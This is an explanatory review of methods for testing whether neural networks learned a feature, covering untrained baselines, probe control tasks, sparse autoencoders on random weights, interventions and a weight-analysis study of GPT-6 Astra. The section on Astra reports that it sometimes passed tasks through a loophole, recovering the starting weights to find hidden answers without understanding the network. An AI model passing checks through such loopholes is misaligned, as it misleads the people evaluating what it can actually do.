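(The bottom row appears to show the evolved originals, and the optimizers appear to be in this order.) Muon also reached a lower loss than Adam, so better optimization was associated with higher scores. Even the best pruned networks scored less than half as high as the evolved ones.

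These numbers are hard to interpret because it is unclear what the judge was measuring. Do and colleagues say that a weight passes if the judge answers "Yes", meaning the new picture still shows the same object. But in the prompt they give, they ask whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, such as losing a part or becoming a different object, so a "Yes" can mean nearly the opposite. The judge was also a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, and the researchers validated it mainly by noting that its scores agreed with their own impression of the images.

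The score has other weaknesses even if the judge was asked the right question. A weight with no effect on the picture would still pass. The score also depends on the scale of the weights. If we multiply a copying neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the picture stays the same, but adding 0.5 to an outgoing weight then has ten times the effect.

Do and colleagues explain their results by arguing that wide or deep networks can draw a picture in many more untidy ways than tidy ones, so training rarely finds a tidy one. In a separate test, they trained small ReLU networks to add up three striped patterns. Networks with six neurons per layer were the most likely to develop neurons that each responded to a single pattern. Wider networks were less likely to do so, as predicted.

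But the calculation behind this explanation is inconsistent. For two layers of six neurons each, the predicted share of tidy solutions is nearly all in the text, at most 56% by the formula, and 0.26% in a table. The experiment therefore supports the claim that extra width makes tidy features rarer, but not the theory's numbers.

### Rewarding regular neurons

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the loss instead of the wiring. The team included Lehman and Stanley, who had also worked on the original comparison. It added an autoencoder, a second network that compresses each neuron's image from 65,536 values to two numbers and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error became part of the drawing network's loss, so training favored neurons with regular images. To keep the autoencoder from adapting to irregular images, the team updated it only on the quarter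 of each image that it reconstructed best.

With this penalty, gradient descent produced a butterfly network with many symmetric neurons. In a second version, the autoencoder compressed a whole layer's activations at each pixel, and many neurons then showed the butterfly's main shape. So gradient descent can reach much more regular features in this architecture if the loss rewards them.

The result depended on the random starting weights and on settings the researchers chose by trial and error. Both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse than a network without the penalty. The first version was more regular than the ordinary network, but it computed some features more than once because many of its neurons were nearly identical.

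Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether regular activations help a network to generalize. They trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a task that shows the same delayed generalization as modular addition. These are the median numbers of training steps before accuracy on unseen problems reached 99%:

| What the autoencoder compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
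| Nothing (no penalty) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Each attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| Each neuron's activations across problems | 48,000 | no median (1 of 8 runs succeeded) |

The large gains came from compressing attention weights. Compressing each neuron's activations, as in the butterfly experiment, only halved the number of steps needed to generalize when weight decay was used, and usually prevented generalization when it wasn't. The transformer experiment shows that pressure towards regularity can speed up generalization, but it doesn't measure how fractured the transformers were.

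### Are large models fractured too?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence is mostly anecdotal. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. A newer example comes from a 2026 study that Sheppard and colleagues cite, in which GPT-5's ability to follow instructions dropped by 18.3% when researchers altered prompts without changing their meaning.

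Such failures are weak evidence about internal features. GPT-3 could have had a single mechanism for addition that sometimes received the wrong numbers. Correct answers aren't conclusive either, since the trained skull network draws a perfect skull. A direct test would be to edit the activations a model uses to add pencils and check whether its answers about chickens change in the same way.

Studies of internal mechanisms are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT that found many rules for particular squares. One of them marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would state one rule for the whole board, but separate rules may be the natural solution for this architecture, because the network receives each square as an unrelated symbol and doesn't automatically reuse weights across squares.

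Sheppard and colleagues also point to evidence of regular features in large models, where researchers have found orderly arrangements for weekdays, colors and counting. They suggest that models may represent topics with plenty of training data in a unified way and rarer topics in a fractured way. They haven't tested this, and they write that the field needs better measures of fracture. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that minimizing prediction error systematically produces fractured representations, but reports no experiments.

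Kumar and colleagues also suggested that a network trained on many skulls might eventually learn their common symmetry. In the closest experiment so far, Do and colleagues trained a single network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture. Its neurons remained disorganized even after pruning. But three pictures of different objects have much less in common than many skulls would, so this result doesn't rule out that training on many skulls would help.

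## Features found in untrained networks

An untrained network is easier to get for comparison than a hand-built or evolved one, which someone must first find. It needs only the trained network's architecture and random weights. Because it has learned nothing, any feature that a method finds in it comes from the architecture, the input or the method itself.

In a well-known example of this kind of control from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test of BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomized. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of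 the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. About 50 of every 1,000 unrelated measurements pass that test by chance, and a standard correction removes such cases. It is harder to catch results that are well above chance but no better than those from a randomized network.

### Why random layers leave features decodable

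Random weights scramble the input but seldom destroy the information in it. Suppose two neurons compute

a = x₁ + 2x₂ and b = 3x₁ + 5x₂.

Then 2b − 5a = x₁, so a linear probe can read x₁ although neither neuron represents it alone. A probe can almost always recover the inputs this way from a random linear layer with at least as many neurons as inputs. In a language model, each word starts as a fixed vector. Even if these vectors are random, a probe can learn to recognize the one for "terrible" and predict the sentiment from it.

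Random ReLU neurons can even make a feature linearly decodable that wasn't before. Take a neuron with the arbitrary weights 0.8 and 0.5 and the bias −0.6, and a probe that sees this neuron alongside the two input bits, as it could in a network with residual connections:

| x₁ | x₂ | h = ReLU(0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.6) | Probe: 1.8x₁ + x₂ − 4h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
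| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The probe decodes XOR perfectly even though the neuron is untrained. Almost any other neuron would work, as long as the sum of its outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) differs from the sum of its outputs for (0,1) and (1,0). This method doesn't extend to the parity of 30 bits, because random neurons barely correlate with it.

A probe's score on the trained network therefore matters less than how far it exceeds the score on an untrained copy. For example, non-linear probes decode the Othello board far more accurately from the trained network than from its untrained copy. But a trained network may still rely on a feature that shows no such gap. Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied heavily on an easy feature that probes could already decode before training.

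### Control tasks with random labels

A probe may also learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task and a control task. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be number 12 and "ran" always number 31. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

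They applied this to ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers that combine each word with its context. For comparison, they put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, lower layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, lower layer | 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
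| ELMo, upper layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On the lower layer, replacing the linear probe with the larger one raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real part-of-speech labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe is much better at memorizing, which could easily account for its tiny advantage on the real labels. Shrinking its hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

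Probes predict part of speech only slightly more accurately from ELMo's upper layer than from the untrained network. But the random labels show that word identity is much harder to read from the upper layer. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe on the untrained network can label many words correctly by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe on the upper layer can't rely on this as much, so it must be using something that training added.

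The untrained network was a sufficient control for another task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. A simple probe was right 79.9% of the time on the untrained network and 89.7% of the time on ELMo's lower layer. Word identity helps less on this task because the answer depends on the rest of the sentence.

Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one random label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially with a random model. The control task therefore measures both how much the probe can memorize and how well the activations preserve word identity, so it is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

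### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe finds only the feature someone trained it to find. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, produce a long list of candidate features without labels. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of non-negative numbers z₁, z₂, …, called latents, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each latent has its own direction d. A common training loss is the squared error of this reconstruction plus λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). With directions of length 1, the activations (3, 4) could be 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), at a penalty of 7λ, or 5 × (0.6, 0.8), at a penalty of 5λ. The loss prefers the single direction, if the autoencoder has room for it. Other versions simply keep the largest few latents and set the rest to zero. Either way, each latent is active on few inputs, and researchers hope that it corresponds to one feature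 of the network.

There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other texts. If the predictions are accurate, the latent gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the automated interpretability score detects learning. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies, they matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. The scores dropped to about chance only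 when the researchers replaced a trained network's input for each word with a new random vector every time the word appeared.

The likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

An autoencoder may still recover the sparse list z, because only the directions change. In small experiments, random ReLU networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect dominates in transformers.

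In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the paper's first version, defenders of the method accepted the result but attributed it to the score. Many latents in random transformers respond to a single token (a word or part of a word), and "active on this token" is the easiest description to get right. One reply quoted a control experiment from Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, in which the researchers found many single-token features in a random one-layer model but couldn't make sense of most of the others.

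Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, and the results support this defense. Entropy is 0 bits if one token accounts for all the activation and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. In trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models, it stayed low. High entropy alone isn't enough to show learning, because the control with inconsistent word vectors also had it, even though its latents couldn't be described. A latent that activates across many tokens and still has an accurate description is better evidence.

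### Other measures, and random parts in the autoencoder

Several comparisons from 2026 suggest other ways to tell trained networks from random ones. In one of them, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), autoencoders on a random GPT-2 again produced well-described latents, but these didn't recur in autoencoders trained from a different random start. Some of the latents from the trained GPT-2 did recur.

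That share depends heavily on the settings. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of latents had a close match in a second autoencoder trained on the same language model. A low match rate therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing, and a rate is informative only when compared with a random network's rate under the same settings.

Trained and random language models also differed clearly when studied through their original dimensions instead of an autoencoder. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applied the same search to three trained models and to randomly initialized copies, and scored how well a few dimensions could detect each of 175 features. The average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for the random ones. Two of the random models had no feature above the threshold of 0.75, and the third had 11. However, the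 paper used only one set of random weights per model.

Standard tests of autoencoder quality are less dependable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a widely used collection of these tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The most dependable measure in the audit scores how well a few latents predict a known concept, but even this did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

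A different control keeps the language model trained and randomizes part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze either the encoder or the decoder's directions at random values. In a looser version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. For one common autoencoder design, the best of these baselines nearly matched the fully trained autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from latents (0.69 against 0.72).

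They also matched it on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). This test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

Directions in the softer version still have plenty of room to learn, so "random" is too strong a word for them. A vector of length 1 can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with any chosen perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. With completely frozen directions, causal editing scored only 0.57 to 0.62. Scores for prediction from a single latent fell less, and at one setting matched the fully trained score of 0.70. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

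Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four sparse autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. As with other analyses based on variance, a good reconstruction can leave out most of the features. This is a reason to doubt the scores, but it doesn't show that the language model lacks the features an autoencoder misses, or that every latent is an artefact.

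### Removing a decodable feature

None of the scores for descriptions or decodability shows whether the network uses a feature. A more direct test is to remove the feature and see what happens to the output. If v is a vector of length 1 along the feature's direction, the edit

new activations = activations − (v · activations) v

erases everything along v. Prieto and colleagues did something similar to their network that compares the locations of American cities. Its accuracy collapsed when they erased the directions that carried the cities' coordinates, but fell only slightly when they kept nothing except those directions, which erases far more. The loss of the coordinates, rather than damage from editing in general, must therefore explain most of the drop.

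Without such a comparison, removal can mislead either way. Suppose a network recognizes ducks only by the water around them. If nearly all the ducks in the probe's training photographs are on water, a probe for "duck" may find the direction for water. Erasing that direction ruins the network's answers, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network detects ducks rather than water. Photographs of ducks on grass would reveal the mistake.

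Backup copies can make a feature look unused when the network does use it. If two neurons both output 1 when a feature is present, and the network answers yes when their sum exceeds 0.5, deleting just one of them doesn't change the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists backup copies as a common reason why removal fails to change behavior.

An edit can also work by a route that the network never uses. Consider three neurons and a feature F that is 0 or 1:

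h₁ = F, h₂ = 0, h₃ = F, output = h₃ + 2h₂.

The network gets F from h₃. It doesn't use h₁, and h₂ is zero on every real input. A probe can still read F along the direction (1, 1, 0), because h₁ varies with F. If an input has F = 0, setting the strength along that direction to its value for F = 1 adds (½, ½, 0) to the activations. The output then becomes 2 × ½ = 1, as if F were present. The edit works only because it makes h₂ nonzero. Editing h₁ alone would have shown that the output doesn't depend on h₁.

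Counting the latents that affect the output has a similar weakness. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimated that 328 latents of a trained autoencoder affected the model's output. Replacing the encoder with a random matrix raised the estimate to 3,040, because the random encoder activated nearly every latent, and each one fed into a decoder direction that the model was sensitive to.

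Experiments that add a feature also need a control, because adding a large vector in any direction may change a model's behavior. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), between 15% and 31% of random directions, depending on the layer, had effects consistent enough to classify, compared with 74% to 79% of selected latents. But no random direction reproduced the specific effects that supported the main claims, such as bringing out the model's assistant persona.

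Strengthening a latent may have a real effect that doesn't match the latent's description. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes latents that were most active on statements like "as an AI". Strengthening these latents could produce a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

### Constructed weights and trained weights

Interpretability methods can be tested on networks whose workings are already known, but success there may not carry over to trained networks. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, November 2026) tested whether it does when a language model analyzes and edits the weights. The study gave GPT-6 Astra 210 tasks involving small networks. The model had to build networks to a specification, change them (by repairing, editing, compressing, converting, merging or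 adapting them), or analyze them (by identifying a property, diagnosing a fault or verifying a claim). It could write programs to analyze the weights, but it couldn't train anything and could run a network at most 50 times.

Astra passed all 478 attempts on networks whose weights the researchers had written with a program. In one task, a recurrent network of about 20 neurons contained six hidden counters, and Astra had to say after how many steps each output would repeat. The answer could exceed 10 trillion, but a run showed only 1,024 steps. Astra read the counters' periods from the weights without ever running the network, combined them with the Chinese remainder theorem, and was right in all 20 cases.

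Most groups of tasks came in several levels of difficulty. These are the average pass rates at the easiest and hardest levels:

| Weights | Answer depends on unseen real data? | Groups of tasks | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | no | 21 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained | no | 6 | 100% | 84% |
| Trained | yes | 20 | 78% | 55% |

The groups behind the 100% and 55% figures differ both in whether their weights were trained and in whether their answers could depend on data that Astra couldn't see, such as hidden photographs. Every task that supplied weights and depended on such data used trained weights. The fairest comparison is between the groups that didn't depend on unseen data, where the gap at the hardest level is 16 points. That comparison includes only six groups with trained weights, and the tasks differed. The researchers also chose the levels to find where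 Astra began to fail, so the decline isn't a statistical test. Network size probably doesn't explain the gap, because the largest constructed network had about 2.4 million parameters and the trained ones had at most about 400,000.

Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier for 20 dog and cat breeds so that each new class combined two similar breeds. It averaged the two breeds' weights, or nearly so, and failed all ten times. Suppose the two breeds have the templates (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a photograph of the first has the features (1, 0). The first breed's template scores 4, but the averaged template, (2, 2), scores only 2 and loses to a rival class with the template (3, 0), which scores 3. Taking the larger of each pair of weights gives (4, 4), which scores 4 and beats the rival. That rule works on eight of the ten networks, but Astra found it only after the researchers mentioned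 that the features were never negative.

Astra merged pairs of trained classifiers correctly in all 70 cases where it could prove from the signs of the weights that certain ReLUs never received a negative sum. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani trace the failures they examined to assumptions that Astra didn't check, or checked only on images it had made itself.

The gap also depends on which model does the interpreting. On 15 of the hardest attempts involving hidden photographs, Astra passed one and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 14. Some of this improvement is due to chance, because the researchers had picked cases where the older model did worst.

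Astra sometimes answered correctly without understanding the network. In early versions of some tasks, it reconstructed the random starting weights from traces that training had left untouched, and used those weights to find the hidden answers. After the researchers closed this loophole, its passes on one task fell from four out of five to none.

### Supporting the claim "this network learned feature F"

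The claim should first name the network, the layer, the feature and the data, as Lee and colleagues recommend. Five checks can then support it.

1. **Untrained baseline.** Apply the whole method to several copies of the network with random weights, including the training of any probe or autoencoder. In *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, researchers compared each result with five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations, and counted it only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of that group.
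2. **Control task.** Train the same probe on random labels that are as regular as the real ones. Shuffling the labels from point to point was useless in *PhysSAE*, because every smoothly varying property easily beat the jumbled version.
3. **Intervention.** Predict how the output should change, then remove or alter F. Make an equally large edit in random directions, and check that unrelated behavior stays the same. If nothing changes, look for backup copies before concluding that the network doesn't use F.
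4. **New inputs.** Repeat the probe and the intervention on inputs where F is present without its usual companions, such as ducks on grass.
5. **Several training runs.** Retrain the probe or autoencoder to see whether the result depends on its random start. Then retrain the network itself. A feature that appears in only one run may still be real, but it is poor evidence that this architecture and this data tend to produce it.
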